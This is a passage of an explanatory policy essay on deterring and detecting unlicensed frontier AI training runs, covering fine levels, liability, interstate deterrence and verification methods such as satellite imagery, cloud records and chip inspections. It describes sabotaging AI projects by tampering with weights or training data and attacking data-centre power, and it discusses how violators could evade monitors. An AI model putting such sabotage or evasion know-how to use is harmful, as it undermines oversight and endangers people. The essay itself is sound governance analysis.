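That penalty depends on severity and cannot exceed $1 million per violation, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation TFAIA SB 53* (2025). It also applies to a large developer that breaks its own published safety framework or makes statements the law prohibits. An earlier version of the bill had a maximum of $10 million, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis.

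In the European Union, the Commission may fine a provider of a general-purpose AI model up to 3% of its worldwide turnover in the previous year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The European Commission's *Article 101*, consolidated to July 2026, requires the violation to be intentional or negligent. The Commission can fine providers for breaching their duties, refusing to supply documents, giving misleading information or denying it access to a model for evaluation. It must consider how serious the violation was and how long it lasted when setting the fine, which the Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase.

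The table applies these maximums to the example as if each law prohibited the unlicensed run, though neither does. It assumes a 50% chance of punishment.

| Fine | Amount for the firm | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 maximum, one violation | $1 million | $500,000 |
| AI Act maximum, 3% of turnover | $30 million | $15 million |
| Smallest fine that deters the run | Just over $1 billion | Just over $500 million |
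| Expected harm divided by chance of punishment | $2 billion | $1 billion |

A $1 million cap would not deter this firm even if punishment were certain. California's attorney general would need to prove more than 500 violations, each at the maximum penalty, before the total exceeded the firm's $500 million gain. The European fine is thirty times as large but only 6% of the gain. If the chance of punishment is 50%, the expected cost of a fine of 3% of turnover exceeds $500 million only for a company with a turnover above $33 billion. A company of that size would probably gain more than $500 million from the run.

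These penalties look stronger when compared with the duties they were written to enforce. A developer that neglects those duties saves money on paperwork, tests or security, and perhaps some time. At a 50% chance of punishment, SB 53's maximum penalty can deter an omission that saves less than $500,000, such as failing to publish a document, but it won't make an unwilling developer spend $20 million on protecting its weights. At the same odds, the European fine can deter omissions that save up to 1.5% of a year's turnover. A legislature that turned one of these laws into a licence requirement would therefore need to rewrite the penalties too.

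California's vetoed SB 1047 would have tied the fine to the cost of the compute, at up to 10% for a first violation and 30% for later ones, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. The fine would grow with the size of the run, which helps with marginal deterrence. But at a 50% chance of punishment, a 10% fine would outweigh a $500 million gain only if the compute cost more than $10 billion.

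The same calculation applies to New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315. Any fixed maximum penalty in such a law would have to exceed $500 million to deter the training run if punishment were certain, and $1 billion if the chance of punishment were 50 percent.

### Prison terms and other costs

Unlike the AI laws, US export law includes prison terms. Prison is expensive for the state, so Polinsky and Shavell would use fines first, until the offender's wealth runs out. But they also see a case for imprisoning employees even when the company can pay. A company can control its staff only by withholding pay or dismissing them, and an employee with modest savings may have little to lose that way. If a court fines the employee, the company can quietly pay the fine, but it can't serve a prison sentence for them. An executive who would earn a bonus from an illegal sale or an unlicensed run may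 therefore fear a short prison term more than a fine that shareholders would mostly bear.

Violators may suffer other losses. Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act* lists possible loss of goodwill among AI users and lawsuits by whistleblowers who suffer retaliation. Business customers may cancel contracts, and a regulator may exclude the firm from certain markets. If R is the value of these losses, the condition becomes p × (f + R) > g. With the European fine of $30 million and a 50% chance of punishment, R would have to exceed $970 million, nearly a year's turnover for the firm.

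R can be somewhat smaller if customers react when the run becomes public rather than when the developer is fined. If the chance of the run becoming public is 80% and the chance of a fine remains 50%, R has to exceed about $606 million. It is doubtful that an unlicensed run would cost a developer that much. Customers readily punish a company whose product has hurt them, but this product would probably have hurt nobody, and some customers might want the more capable model. Exclusion from public contracts or a large market is a more dependable penalty because a government can decide on it in advance.

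Companies often settle with the authorities before trial, which weakens deterrence. Polinsky and Shavell note that companies would not settle unless it made the sanction less painful. A legislator who wants a given expected fine should therefore base it on what firms are likely to pay after negotiation, not on the statutory maximum.

### Evidence on certainty and severity

In the basic formula, p and f count equally, so doubling the chance of punishment has the same effect as doubling the penalty. Research on crime suggests that the chance of being caught matters more. The National Institute of Justice's *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016), which summarizes an earlier review by Nagin, calls the certainty of being caught "a vastly more powerful deterrent than the punishment". Tyler (2024), in *Perceptual Deterrence*, ranks certainty first, speed second and severity last.

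Nagin puts little weight on the older comparisons between American states, the kind of data Becker relied on. High crime may lead a state to change its punishments just as punishments may change crime, and prison reduces crime partly by locking offenders up, which is not deterrence. He finds five studies of imprisonment convincing:

| Study | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Weisburd and colleagues | Randomised trial of ways to make people pay court fines | The threat of a short, near-certain jail term greatly increased payment |
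| Helland and Tabarrok | Californians with two "strikes", facing 25 years or more for a third, against similar people with one | Arrest rates about 20% lower |
| Raphael and Ludwig | Richmond, Virginia, before and after longer sentences for gun crime, against other cities | No apparent effect |
| Lee and McCrary | Young people in Florida just before and after 18, when adult penalties begin | Very small, statistically insignificant fall in offending |
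| Hjalmarsson | Survey of young men across the same age limit | Perceived risk of jail for car theft up 5.2 percentage points, no clear change in behaviour |

Police presence has more consistent effects. In a randomised experiment, Sherman and Weisburd had police roughly double their patrols at high-crime places, and crime calls fell by 6% to 13%. Seven of nine similar evaluations found significant reductions. Klick and Tabarrok studied terrorism alerts in Washington, D.C., which apparently raised police numbers around the National Mall by half for reasons unrelated to local crime. Crime there fell during the alerts.

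Nagin concludes that the risk of apprehension in particular deters people. There is little evidence on whether a higher chance of conviction or prison deters them once the police have caught someone. He also thinks that police deter mainly by being visible before a crime, and he doubts that better investigations afterwards do much to raise the risk of being caught. For compute rules, this suggests that inspectors or monitoring equipment that a developer knows about while planning a training run would deter more than a skilled team that reconstructs the run a year later.

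It is less clear why certainty should matter more than severity. Becker's explanation is that offenders like risk. Nagin suggests that an arrest brings shame and the loss of a job or friends whatever the sentence, so being caught is already much of the punishment. He also argues that longer sentences have diminishing returns, because the first months in prison deter people but adding five years to a twenty-year sentence hardly does.

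All of this evidence concerns individuals, and mostly street crime. A company planning a five-month training run has lawyers who can look up the fine and estimate the odds of being caught, so it probably pays more attention to the size of the penalty than an eighteen-year-old stealing a car does. The evidence on long sentences shows that adding to an already severe punishment achieves little, but a $1 million fine is very light for a firm with $2 billion in assets, so that evidence is no reason to keep AI fines at their current level.

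A case in Nagin's review suggests that visible policing may also matter less for business offences. When German soldiers arrested the entire Danish police force in September 1944, robbery rose sharply, but fraud was less affected. Fraud depends less on whether an officer is nearby, and an unlicensed run hidden inside a firm's ordinary computing would be more like fraud than robbery. But large-scale compute is concentrated in a few large data centres, which are easier to watch than a country's bookkeeping. The police experiments worked partly because crime was also concentrated, with 3% of addresses and intersections in Minneapolis producing half of all calls to the police.

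Only a handful of firms could attempt such a run, so there is also little experience to show the real chance of punishment. A firm acts on the chance it perceives, which can differ from the true one for years. Polinsky and Shavell warn that spending more on detection may have little effect until potential violators notice. One well-publicised case against a large developer could change the perceived chance more than several years of additional inspections that get little publicity. If a regulator let the first violation pass, every other firm might take its fines less seriously.

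## Violators whom penalties do not reach

Inspections can make a fine more likely, but they can't raise a violator's asset limit, which is the most it can pay. For the firm in the standing example, that limit is $2 billion, so no fine can outweigh the $500 million gain unless the chance of punishment is above 25%.

Liability for harm reaches the limit much sooner, because the firm's expected cost is at most 1% of $2 billion, or $20 million. The table shows both limits for firms of different sizes, each of which would gain $500 million from the same run.

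| What the firm can pay | Chance of punishment needed for a fine to deter | Expected payment under liability alone |
|---|---|---|
| $400 million | No chance is high enough | $4 million |
| $1 billion | Above 50% | $10 million |
| $2 billion | Above 25% | $20 million |
| $10 billion | Above 5% | $100 million |
| $50 billion | Above 1% | $500 million |

The asset limit also reduces spending on safety. Logue imagines a product with a 1 in 100,000 chance of doing $10 million of harm, or an expected harm of $100 per unit. A company with only $2 million in assets would face an expected liability cost of $20 per unit, whereas a tax equal to the expected harm would cost it the full $100. In the standing example, a safeguard that removed the risk of disaster would be worth up to $1 billion to society, but liability gives the firm reason to spend at most $20 million on it.

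Act-based sanctions ease the problem because the fine doesn't have to match the worst possible damage. Whether the fine deters the firm then depends mainly on how often the regulator finds prohibited runs.

The most a firm can lose to a fine is its wealth when the fine falls due. Much of an AI developer's value may lie in its staff, its models and its investors' expectations, and these can disappear quickly once a regulator intervenes. If the firm expects to have only $1 billion left by then, the chance of punishment must exceed 50% to deter it. A firm can also deliberately reduce what it stands to lose by training through a subsidiary that rents its chips and owns almost nothing. Legislators can counter this by making the parent company liable for the fine.

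Shavell suggests that an injunction, a court order to stop, may work best against a firm that could do great harm and has few assets. An injunction does not depend on the firm's wealth if officials can enforce it, for instance by cutting off the data centre's power. But they have to learn of the run while it is still under way.

### Insurance, punitive damages and personal liability

Compulsory insurance for the full $100 billion would make the run unprofitable, but insurers have limited assets too. If the most an insurer could pay out were $10 billion, its expected payout would be $100 million and the premium would not be much higher. The firm could buy the policy, train the model and keep nearly $400 million. Cover would have to be more than $50 billion before the premium exceeded the gain. The state could insure the rest and charge for it, but that charge would in effect be a tax on the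 run.

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, law professor Gabriel Weil accepts that current American liability law cannot handle catastrophic AI risk, because most of the expected harm comes from disasters too large for anyone to compensate. He proposes punitive damages for near misses, which are smaller accidents that reveal a risk of disaster. The developer would pay for both the small harm and the disaster that could have happened. According to a Harvard College talk announcement (2026), his scheme also includes strict liability, under which a developer pays even if it took proper care, and insurance requirements that increase with a model's dangerous capabilities. Those capabilities may become clear only after training, so the insurance requirement could stop a prohibited run only if developers had to buy the insurance before the run began.

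Suppose the flaw that could cause the $100 billion disaster also has a 10% chance of causing a $50 million accident first. To make the firm bear the full $1 billion of expected harm, a court would have to award punitive damages of about $10 billion after the accident. The firm has only $2 billion, so its expected payment is about $200 million, which is ten times what ordinary liability would cost it but less than half of its gain. Unless the firm carried insurance that paid punitive damages, the threat of them would deter it only if more than a quarter of these runs led to such an accident.

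Some dangers, such as a stolen model helping a terrorist make a pathogen, may produce no near misses. In a post for the Institute for Law & AI, Weil concedes that liability has trouble with uninsurable risks of this kind. In an online discussion, *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, he adds that he isn't sure any politically viable policy would reduce them much. Developers might also learn to prevent small accidents without making a disaster less likely. Weil would therefore tie the damages to how strongly the risk of small accidents is correlated with the risk of disaster.

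Ramakrishnan argues in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* that the prospect of liability discourages developers from investigating and disclosing new risks, even though society relies heavily on them to discover those risks. A court would need this information to set damages for a near miss. Ramakrishnan calls liability alone "not only inadequate but in certain respects perverse" and wants public bodies or neutral experts to check developers' precautions in advance. He also prefers liability for carelessness to strict liability, because strict liability ignores the benefits a model brings to people other than its developer. That objection has little force against a prohibited run, which the legislature has already judged not worth the risk.

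Weil gives liability a larger role. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), he rejects the view of Ramakrishnan and two co-authors that liability should mostly fill gaps until regulators take over. In a reply to another critic, posted by the Institute for Law & AI, he argues that liability works without prior agreement about how dangerous AI is, because the payments grow with the injuries people suffer. This is an advantage for ordinary accidents. After a near miss, however, a court would have to estimate how likely a disaster had been, and people disagree about that as much as they do when setting rules in advance.

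Making managers personally liable can help because a salaried manager may have more to lose, relative to the gain, than the firm does. If an executive has $20 million in savings and expects a $3 million bonus from the run, a fine can deter them when the chance of punishment is above 15%. Personal liability makes less difference for a founder whose whole fortune is a one-tenth stake in the firm. The founder would gain $50 million and could lose $200 million, so the threshold is again 25%. Prison terms are not limited by a person's assets, but managers can move abroad, and those who give orders may leave little evidence.

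### Outside the reach of the courts

A foreign developer may be rich and still have a low asset limit. Suppose it owns $2 billion but keeps only $100 million where the regulator's courts could seize it. Even if it were sure to be fined, the fine could not outweigh a $500 million gain from breaking the rules. Threatening to bar the developer from the country's market increases what it stands to lose, but only if it sells there or plans to.

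Criminal groups hide their names and their money, so a court may be unable to identify a defendant or find an account to seize. Their members already face prison for theft or extortion, and a further charge for using a stolen model would add little deterrence. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes keeping chips and dangerous model weights away from terrorist groups and small pariah states, because deterrence works only on opponents who weigh the consequences.

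Penalties may also fail to deter a domestic firm that expects a large enough prize. Suppose the firm's managers believe the run has a 10% chance of winning them a position worth $1 trillion. They would value the run at $100 billion, fifty times the firm's total assets. They may be wrong, but deterrence depends on what they believe. They might also expect that success would make the firm so useful to the government that nobody would collect the fine. A firm close to bankruptcy may gamble because it will soon lose its assets anyway. To stop either firm, the authorities have to block the run or take away the model.

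### Deterrence between states

No court can make a major power pay a fine for training a model, but states can still deter one another. Around 1960, the political scientist Glenn Snyder distinguished two ways to do this. Deterrence by punishment means threatening to hurt a state if it commits the act, for example by imposing sanctions after a training run. Deterrence by denial means convincing the state that the attempt would fail, for example by having a credible ability to wreck the run before it finishes. Denial overlaps with prevention, but it deters only if the other side knows about the obstacle.

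When a violator has much to gain, prevention alone has to be very reliable to deter it. Suppose a government values sole possession of a superior AI system at $10 trillion and the project would cost $500 billion. It will go ahead unless it thinks the chance of success is below 5%. A 50% chance of sanctions that would cost it $1 trillion raises the project's expected cost to $1 trillion, so a rival only has to reduce the chance of success to 10%. Governments don't calculate this neatly, and one that fears for its survival may risk almost any penalty.

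### Threatening to disable a rival's AI project

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that major powers can deter each other mostly by denial. They are concerned about superintelligence, AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. If a state loses control of such a system, every other state is in danger, and if the state keeps control, its rivals may no longer be able to resist it. Either way, the rivals have a reason to disable the project before it is finished. Hendrycks and colleagues call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, in which a nuclear attack would bring devastating retaliation.

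A state would start by spying on the project, for example through a security flaw in the developers' phones. It could then have insiders tamper with the weights or training data so that the training run produced a disappointing model. If secret sabotage failed, it could launch an open cyberattack on the data centre's cooling or power supply, and then might turn to missiles. The last step would be to threaten targets unrelated to AI, and only that step is purely punishment.

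According to the paper, this standoff needs no lengthy treaty negotiations because large AI projects are already easy to sabotage. A state could bury its data centres, but construction would take three to five times as long, total spending would reach several hundred billion dollars, and insiders and hackers could still get at the chips. Hendrycks and colleagues nevertheless want states to maintain the standoff deliberately. They propose that governments make clear which provocations would lead to which attacks, build data centres far from cities and agree not to fortify them. They also want governments to admit inspectors, so that rivals can tell a dangerous project from a data centre that serves ordinary users.

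The most serious objection to deterrence is that it could lead to military escalation. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) raises this concern and warns that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattack, only the threat of missile strikes would remain. It also questions whether deterrence could halt progress permanently, but argues that a threat would be useful if it slowed both sides and removed their incentive to race.

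Hendrycks and colleagues answer that they are describing a standoff, as nuclear strategists did, not recommending attacks. They think missile strikes will probably be unnecessary and suggest that states develop better cyberweapons to avoid them. They intend the standoff to allow time for verification and eventually for slow development under international supervision, not to last for decades.

Cyberattacks, however, the preferred method, are hard to use as a deterrent. Secret sabotage can ruin a run, but it won't deter the next one if the developers take it for an ordinary software fault. A state that demonstrates its cyberweapon to make the threat credible may show its rival which weakness to repair. The paper also notes that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s but did not attack, and China tested its first bomb in 1964. A government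 planning a large AI project might expect its rivals to hesitate in the same way, especially if they couldn't agree on which projects were dangerous enough to attack.

### A treaty that permits force

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would settle that question with a compute threshold. The draft treaty, written at the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, prohibits new training runs above 10^24 FLOP and requires approval and monitoring for those above 10^22. The firm in the standing example would exceed the 10^24 limit tenfold. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility. The United States and China would lead the coalition, and the halt could last for decades.

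States outside the treaty would get no AI chips or chipmaking equipment. Each member would have to punish people who carry out forbidden AI research, with penalties severe enough to deter it. Scher and colleagues cite the fines and prison terms in the American Atomic Energy Act of 1946 as a precedent.

A member state accused of cheating would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. An Executive Council, whose only members at first would be the United States and China, could order an inspection, and the accused state would have to open the site within 24 hours. If the Council found a violation, it could demand closer monitoring, make the state give up hardware, call for sanctions or recommend what the draft calls Protective Actions.

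Protective Actions include cyber sabotage, chip seizures and military strikes on AI hardware. A state could take them if it had credible evidence of a violation, but it would first have to try measures such as sanctions or an appeal to the UN Security Council, unless there was no time. It would have to state publicly what it was attacking and when it would stop. Other members would promise not to retaliate. The attacker would not need to prove what the developer intended, because the draft treats unauthorised development beyond its limits as an attempt to build superintelligence. A member could leave after 12 months' notice, but it would have to remove or disable its large groups of chips and could still face Protective Actions afterwards.

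Hendrycks and colleagues dismiss a voluntary moratorium because states would break a treaty that lacked verification and the threat of force. This draft treaty has both, but it is weakest against cheating by one of the two leading powers, the United States and China. The Council decides by consensus, so either country could apparently block an inspection of its own site or a finding against itself. The other would then have to rely on its own intelligence services and on Protective Actions, which need no prior approval from the Council. The treaty would then depend on the same threat as MAIM, although its numerical limit and complaints procedure would still make a mistaken attack on a harmless data centre less likely.

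The precedents for force come from more unequal conflicts. Scher and colleagues cite the 1998 bombing of Iraq, the Stuxnet computer attack on Iran's uranium centrifuges and the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran in June 2025. Neither Iraq nor Iran had nuclear weapons to strike back with. The draft's commentary acknowledges that precedents show such measures are feasible but do not guarantee that they will work. It also notes that India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea acquired nuclear weapons despite the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

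Scher and colleagues admit that neither the United States nor China was worried enough in mid-2025 to accept such a halt. They reply that even a 10% chance of human extinction should persuade leaders who take it seriously, and they propose starting with less demanding transparency measures. Another objection is that tracking chips and researchers would give governments dangerous powers. They answer that without a treaty, perhaps one to ten people could end up controlling superintelligence. This answer is persuasive only if superintelligence is a realistic prospect, since someone who doubts that would be weighing the surveillance against a much smaller danger.

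Better algorithms would weaken this compute limit, as they would any other. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year, as the draft assumes, then after three years a developer could match today's 10^24 FLOP model with about 4 × 10^22 FLOP. The treaty therefore also bans research into better training methods, but this research is harder to monitor than a large data centre because a few people with ordinary computers may be able to do it.

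Scher and colleagues accept another risk by letting states keep their existing chips, because a government that decided to break the treaty could start a large run quickly. Dismantling the chips and the factories that make them would give the coalition more warning, since rebuilding might take a decade or more, but people would lose the use of existing AI models. Sanctions and diplomacy work slowly, so a state that discovered a violator's run late might have only sabotage or a military strike left.

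## Whether a prohibited training run would be found in time

A regulator must discover an unlicensed training run while it is still under way to stop it by switching off the chips, but can fine the developer whenever the run is discovered, even if copies of the weights have already spread.

Suppose a regulator has a 10% chance of discovering the firm's run in any given month, both during training and afterwards. If the run lasts five months, the regulator has a 41% chance (1 − 0.9^5) of discovering it before it ends. The chance of discovering it within two years of its start is 92% (1 − 0.9^24).

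| Chance of discovery each month | Found before the five-month run ends | Found within two years of its start |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 10% | 38% |
| 5% | 23% | 71% |
| 10% | 41% | 92% |
| 20% | 67% | Over 99% |
| 37% | 90% | Nearly 100% |

A firm deciding whether to train cares mostly about the last column, because a fine that arrives after two years still costs money. If every discovery led to a fine, about $550 million would be enough to deter the firm at 10% a month. Even at 2% a month, a fine of just over $1.3 billion would do it, and the firm could pay that much. The regulator would then deter this firm while catching only one run in ten before it ended. (Failed prosecutions would change the result. If the regulator collected a fine in only 63% of the cases it discovered, the fine at 2% a month would have to exceed the firm's $2 billion.)

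The gap between the share of runs found eventually and the share found in time widens if runs become easier to find after training ends. To earn its $500 million, the firm has to use or sell the model, and customers, rivals or former employees may then ask how it came to exist. If the monthly chance of detection is 2% during training and 10% afterwards, the regulator finds 88% of runs within two years but still only 10% in time. An 88% chance of being caught would deter most firms, but a developer beyond the reach of penalties would finish its model nine times out of ten. The expected harm from each of its attempts would fall only from $1 billion to about $900 million. If the regulator found 41% of runs in time, the expected harm would fall to $590 million.

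These figures optimistically assume that each month brings an independent chance of finding a run. Inspectors who miss a run in January may be bound to miss it in February too. If the regulator has a 20% chance each month of finding any given run among half of all runs, and no chance of finding the rest, its average chance in the first month is still 10%. But it finds only 34% of runs in time, and can never find more than 50%.

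Confirming a suspicion also takes time. If a month passes between the first sign and the order to switch off the chips, only signs from the first four months come early enough to stop the run, and the chance of timely detection drops from 41% to 34%. A developer with ten times as many chips could finish in half a month, which at 10% a month leaves a 5% chance of detection before the run ends, although a cluster that large should be easier to notice. If the regulator stops a run in its fifth month, the model has already had more than 80% of its training, so someone also has to secure its weights.

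### Data centres and their power use

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) estimates that satellite images reliably reveal data centres drawing more than about 10 megawatts, enough to run roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Sites of that size need cooling equipment that looks out of place on a fairly small building. Below 10 megawatts, data centres look increasingly like ordinary commercial buildings and are much harder to detect.

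The 10-megawatt figure is based on a single analysis of a small sample, in which an image classifier recognised every data centre above that size and missed every one below it. Intelligence agencies may do better, but the estimate assumes that nobody is trying to hide the site. If the owner is trying to hide it, Koopmanschap and Barten do not rule out undiscovered facilities with 10,000 to 100,000 chips, though they consider the upper end difficult to conceal.

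The firm in the example is well below this range. An H100 performs at most about 10^15 operations a second, so the run needs nearly 800 of them at full speed and more in practice. Even 2,000 chips would draw about 2 megawatts. A run of 10^26 FLOP in the same five months would take ten times as many chips, and satellites could detect a site of that size. Satellite images alone are therefore more useful for enforcing a limit at California's 10^26 FLOP than one at the EU's 10^25.

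Where satellite imagery does reveal a data centre, it can do so before any training starts, because the data centre has to be built first. But little is publicly known about how well the method works. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* presents case studies of two sites, one in the United Arab Emirates and one belonging to the AI company xAI, because there was no public baseline assessment of the method's benefits and limits.

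Electricity records can narrow the search. Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) cites an estimate of about 500 data centres worldwide above 10 megawatts, which is few enough to check one by one. But the computing that chips can do per watt grows about 1.6-fold each year, so in three years a 10-megawatt site could do about four times as much training as one can today.

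A steady, heavy load also does not prove that a site is training AI. Koopmanschap and Barten mention 137 cryptocurrency mining sites in the United States, some drawing up to 500 megawatts. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) writes that climate simulation and financial modelling can also be mistaken for training, and that no published study measures how often power monitoring would raise a false alarm. At a data centre the regulator already knows about, a power meter can narrow the amount of undeclared computing to a range but not to a single figure, according to *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026).

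### Chip registries and cloud records

A chip registry records who owns chips and, ideally, where they are. It can give the earliest warning, because a developer must acquire chips before it can train a model, but it provides little information about how the owner uses them.

Researchers can already trace most chips without a formal registry. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the research organisation Epoch AI has linked 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to an owner, though it has identified the buildings for only 15% of them. They expect that investigators could trace much of the remainder, which would leave around a million chips unaccounted for. That is a small share of the total but enough for several hundred runs the size of the firm's. A registry that began now would miss some of these older chips, so it would need owners' declarations or another way to find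 them.

If the firm rents its chips instead, the cloud provider already records which chips it uses, for how many hours and with what networking as the run happens, because providers need the data for billing and fraud detection. Ansari describes a proposal by Egan and Heim for providers to add up each customer's chip-hours and raise a warning at set fractions of the legal threshold, without looking at the customer's data or code. With a warning at half of 10^25 FLOP, the regulator would hear of the firm's run after about two and a half months.

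Software can also guess from power draw and network traffic whether a job is AI training. In one test, classifiers were right 95% of the time across ten types of model. If they mistook 5% of other jobs for AI training, a provider with 1,000 large jobs unrelated to AI would get 50 false alarms. The classifiers also cannot distinguish licensed from unlicensed training, so the regulator would have to compare each alarm with its list of licences. Nobody has systematically tested them against customers who disguise their work. Cloud records omit developers that own their hardware, and each provider sees only its own customers.

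Regulators have so far rarely used these technical sources to check developers' claims. According to Ansari, the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom all rely on the compute figures that developers report themselves.

### Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence

Employees can reveal that the developer knows it has no licence, which satellites and meters cannot show. They can also speak up at any stage, even while managers are still planning the run. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the think tank RAND that has not yet had formal peer review, counts the people developers credited for well-known models. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, Meta 529 for Llama 3, and Google DeepMind 1,254 for its Gemini models.

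If each of 287 people had a 0.1% chance of reporting an unlicensed run in a given month, independently of the others, the chance of at least one report would be 25% a month and 76% over five months. With 30 people, it would be 3% a month and 14% over five months. In practice, employees influence one another, and managers may tell only a few trusted people that the licence is missing. Baker and colleagues therefore say it is unclear how effective whistleblower programmes would be. They also expect the number of potential witnesses to fall as AI systems take over more of the engineering.

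Inspectors can also interview staff who do not want to talk. Staff who have agreed on a false story may contradict one another under questioning, especially if there are many of them. Better lie detectors would make interviews more reliable, but Baker and colleagues do not recommend developing them, because governments could abuse them.

Intelligence agencies can look for violations without the accused state's cooperation, through informants, intercepted messages and hacking. This makes them important for detecting prohibited runs by foreign developers, who may never let inspectors in. Their evidence is harder to use in public, because an agency may be unwilling to show other governments how it learned of a run, and those governments may not believe the agency without that proof.

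### Shavit's scheme for inspecting chips

Once a regulator knows where the chips are, it can send inspectors, but they can't examine every chip. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Yonadav Shavit, 2023), named after a language model, calculates how many they would need to check. The paper was an early attempt to make compute rules verifiable, and later schemes have built on it.

Under Shavit's scheme, every AI chip occasionally saves a fingerprint of the part of the model's weights it holds. The timing is random, so the developer can't swap in harmless weights just beforehand. The developer also keeps a record of each training run, including its data and settings. Inspectors pick chips at random, read the fingerprints and ask for the matching records. They check whether the recorded training would have produced those weights. Governments track chips from the factory onwards, so that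 a developer can't keep a secret stock out of the sample. Refusing to cooperate also counts against a developer.

One incriminating chip is enough to expose the whole run, so inspectors need to check relatively few. Suppose a company owns 10,000 chips and secretly uses 800 of them for a prohibited run. A random chip has an 8% chance of being one of the 800, so the chance of missing all of them in n checks is 0.92^n, which falls below 10% after 28 checks. Some of the 800 may not have saved a fingerprint yet. If chips save one every ten days on average, 95% will have done so within 30 days, and inspectors will then need 30 checks instead of 28.

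In general, if u is the share of the company's chips that the run uses, r the chance that such a chip has saved a fingerprint and p the desired chance of catching the run, the number of checks is

n ≥ ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − u × r).

Suppose a run uses H FLOP over T days at a company with C chips, each performing *a* operations per day. Then u = H/(*a* × T × C). If chips save f fingerprints per day and inspectors want to find the run within M days of its end, r = 1 − e^(−f × M). Inspectors can spread the n checks over the length of the run, making n × M/T checks in each period of M days.

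Shavit's results for H100 chips, with a 90% chance of discovery within 30 days of the end of the run, include the following.

| Size of run | Checks a year, owner of 1,000 chips | Owner of 100,000 chips | 10 million chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP (GPT-3) | 243 | 24,300 | 2.43 million |
| 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP | 7 | 771 | 77,200 |
| 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP | Too few chips for the run | 60 | 6,020 |

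Large runs are much easier to catch because they use more chips or use them for longer. Shavit estimates that finding a run of about 10^25 FLOP anywhere in the world would take 232,000 checks a year, assuming there are 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. If each inspector made 1,000 checks a year, this would require 232 inspectors. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, had 280 in 2021. Epoch AI's more recent count is 20.2 million chips, which would roughly double the number of inspectors needed if all the chips were as fast as Shavit assumed.

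However, the scheme as calculated can take up to a month after a run ends to find it, which may be too late to secure the weights. It is also designed to catch runs of at least twice the target size, because fingerprints from the early, permitted part of a run are not evidence of a violation. A regulator enforcing a limit of 10^25 FLOP would therefore have to set the target at 5 × 10^24 and make about twice as many checks.

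To catch a run before it finishes, Shavit suggests setting the target at a smaller fraction of the limit and checking chips continuously. With a target of 2 × 10^24 FLOP, inspectors could recognise the firm's run from the second month on, but they would need about five times as many checks as with a target of 10^25 FLOP. They would also find many lawful runs that were never going to reach the limit, and would have to ask each developer how much compute it planned to use. The regulator would need the legal power to ask this, and perhaps to halt a run, before anyone had broken the rule.

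Many chips already in use lack the hardware the scheme needs. Shavit also had no straightforward way to tell whether a chip was training a model or doing something exempt, such as climate modelling, so the scheme would have had to leave some chips unmonitored. He presented it as a high-level design with open problems, not as something governments could adopt at once.

### Combining sources

Baker and colleagues organise the later ideas into six layers of verification:

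- security features built into AI chips, which can log what the chips do
- devices that intercept the data passing between chips
- sensors that measure power draw and similar signals, so that inspectors can compare them with the declared work
- whistleblower programmes
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence

They think each layer could eventually provide meaningful evidence on its own. Their scheme uses satellite images and financial audits only as supplements, because a determined violator could evade them.

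Several layers of detection, each weak alone, can together make timely detection likely if they work independently. Suppose each of the six layers had a 4% chance of revealing the firm's run in a given month. One layer would have an 18% chance of finding the run before it ended, and all six together would have a 71% chance. The layers can also strengthen one another. A state that tampers with chips to defeat the logging needs engineers to do it, and any of those engineers may reveal the tampering.

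A violator can choose where to cheat. Baker and colleagues divide verification into four tasks: checking that developers describe their declared work truthfully, that this work complies with the rules, that known data centres do no large undeclared work, and that there are no hidden data centres. If inspectors would catch 90% of prohibited runs at known data centres but only 10% at hidden ones, a rational violator would build a hidden one, and the regime's real detection rate would be close to 10%.

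Koopmanschap and Barten reach a similar conclusion from eight proposals for international agreements. The proposals focus on what happens inside monitored facilities and pay less attention to finding hidden ones. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden sites to fail first as the compute needed for a dangerous model falls, because smaller sites are easier to mistake for ordinary buildings. New chips are easier to track because they come from a handful of factories. If governments tracked all new chips reliably, they would only need to find the chips made before tracking began.

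Whistleblower programmes, interviews and intelligence need little new technology, but Baker and colleagues expect violators to be able to circumvent the technical layers until researchers have made substantial progress on them. So for the next few years, the chance of finding a well-hidden run probably depends more on the layers that rely on people than on the technical ones.

### The comparison with nuclear inspections

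Supporters of compute rules often take the IAEA as a model. The agency checks that states don't divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, and it bases the time between inspections on how quickly a state could turn the material into a bomb. It checks material that is almost ready for a weapon more often than uranium that a state would still have to enrich, because a yearly visit would be of little use if the conversion took a month.

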